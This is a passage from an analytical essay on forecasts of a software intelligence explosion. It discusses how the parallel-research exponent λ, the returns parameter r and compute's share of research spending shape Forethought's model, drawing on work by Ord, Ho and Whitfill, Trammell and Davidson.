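Better scaffolds could prevent this decline. If the team size at which a given exponent applies doubles whenever software does, the exponent stays constant throughout the explosion, as in Trammell's case where the tools for parallel work keep up. An experimenter could look for such a shift by running scaffolds from successive years with the same AI model on the same task. Using a newer model with each scaffold would make it hard to separate the scaffold's improvement from the model's. If a scaffold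 speeds up teams of every size by the same factor, that gain should be counted in the initial speed-up rather than in λ.

Experiments of this kind cannot settle some features of the forecast. Ord points out that the law of motion is assumed to be a power law, so software reaches infinity at a finite date whenever progress accelerates. His slightly different equation, in which the growth rate is proportional to the logarithm of the software level, also gives accelerating growth but never reaches infinity. Between a millionfold and a billionfold improvement, the growth rate would rise by 50 per cent under Ord's equation and by 41 per cent under the power law with Forethought's medians. Hardly any data could distinguish the two equations, although they imply very different long-run futures.

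### How much the exponent matters

One view is that such refinements matter little compared with the uncertainty in r. Forethought calls its model a "glorified BOTEC" (back-of-the-envelope calculation) and expects that a better sampling method would not significantly change its conclusions. Lowering λ from 0.6 to 0.5 with β fixed reduces r by a sixth, whereas the widest of Ho and Whitfill's 90 per cent intervals for r runs from 0.38 to 2.71.

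Compute could matter even more. Ho and Whitfill estimate that AI companies spend about two thirds of their research money on compute, which would make the labour share α only a third. With compute fixed, this multiplies all their estimates of the returns by a third, which puts them below 1. Their highest central estimate would fall from 1.9 to about 0.63. AI copies would need a λ about 1.6 times that of people to bring it back to 1, which would be a λ of 0.95 if the human value is 0.6.

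The penalty would matter still less if thinking could not replace experiments. The essay *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* describes an argument based on a formula in which even unlimited AI labour speeds up software progress only about 30 times. The table shows how much a millionfold increase in researchers would speed up progress under that formula, with labour and compute weighted equally, and under Forethought's formula.

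| λ | Forethought's formula | Formula with a limit of about 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 16 | 8 |
| 0.8 | 251 | 19 |

Doubling λ multiplies the speed-up by 16 in the first case and by about 2.5 in the second.

On the opposing view, parallel work could decide the outcome, and Trammell's limit on usable researchers supports this. Davidson's 2023 forecasting model was also sensitive to the penalty. In *Increased Parallelization Penalty, All Else Equal, Adds 5 Years to Timeline*, lowering the model's exponent from 0.7 to 0.1 delays full automation by about five years with the best-guess settings and two years with the aggressive ones. But that is an extreme change, since at 0.1 doubling the number of researchers would speed up progress by only 7 per cent. The result also concerns how soon AI automates research, not what happens afterwards.

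Forethought's range for r gives a rough way to judge between these views. The simulation draws r from a log-uniform distribution between 0.4 and 3.6, which gives a 58 per cent chance that progress accelerates at first. If people have a λ of 0.6 and an experiment showed convincingly that AI copies have a λ of 0.4 at the scale of the forecast, every value of r would fall by a third and the chance would drop to 40 per cent. A λ of 0.8 would instead raise the chance from 58 to 71 per cent. Lowering the labour share from a half to a third would have the same effect as lowering λ to 0.4, so a company's records of its spending on people and compute could change the forecast as much as an expensive experiment with agents.
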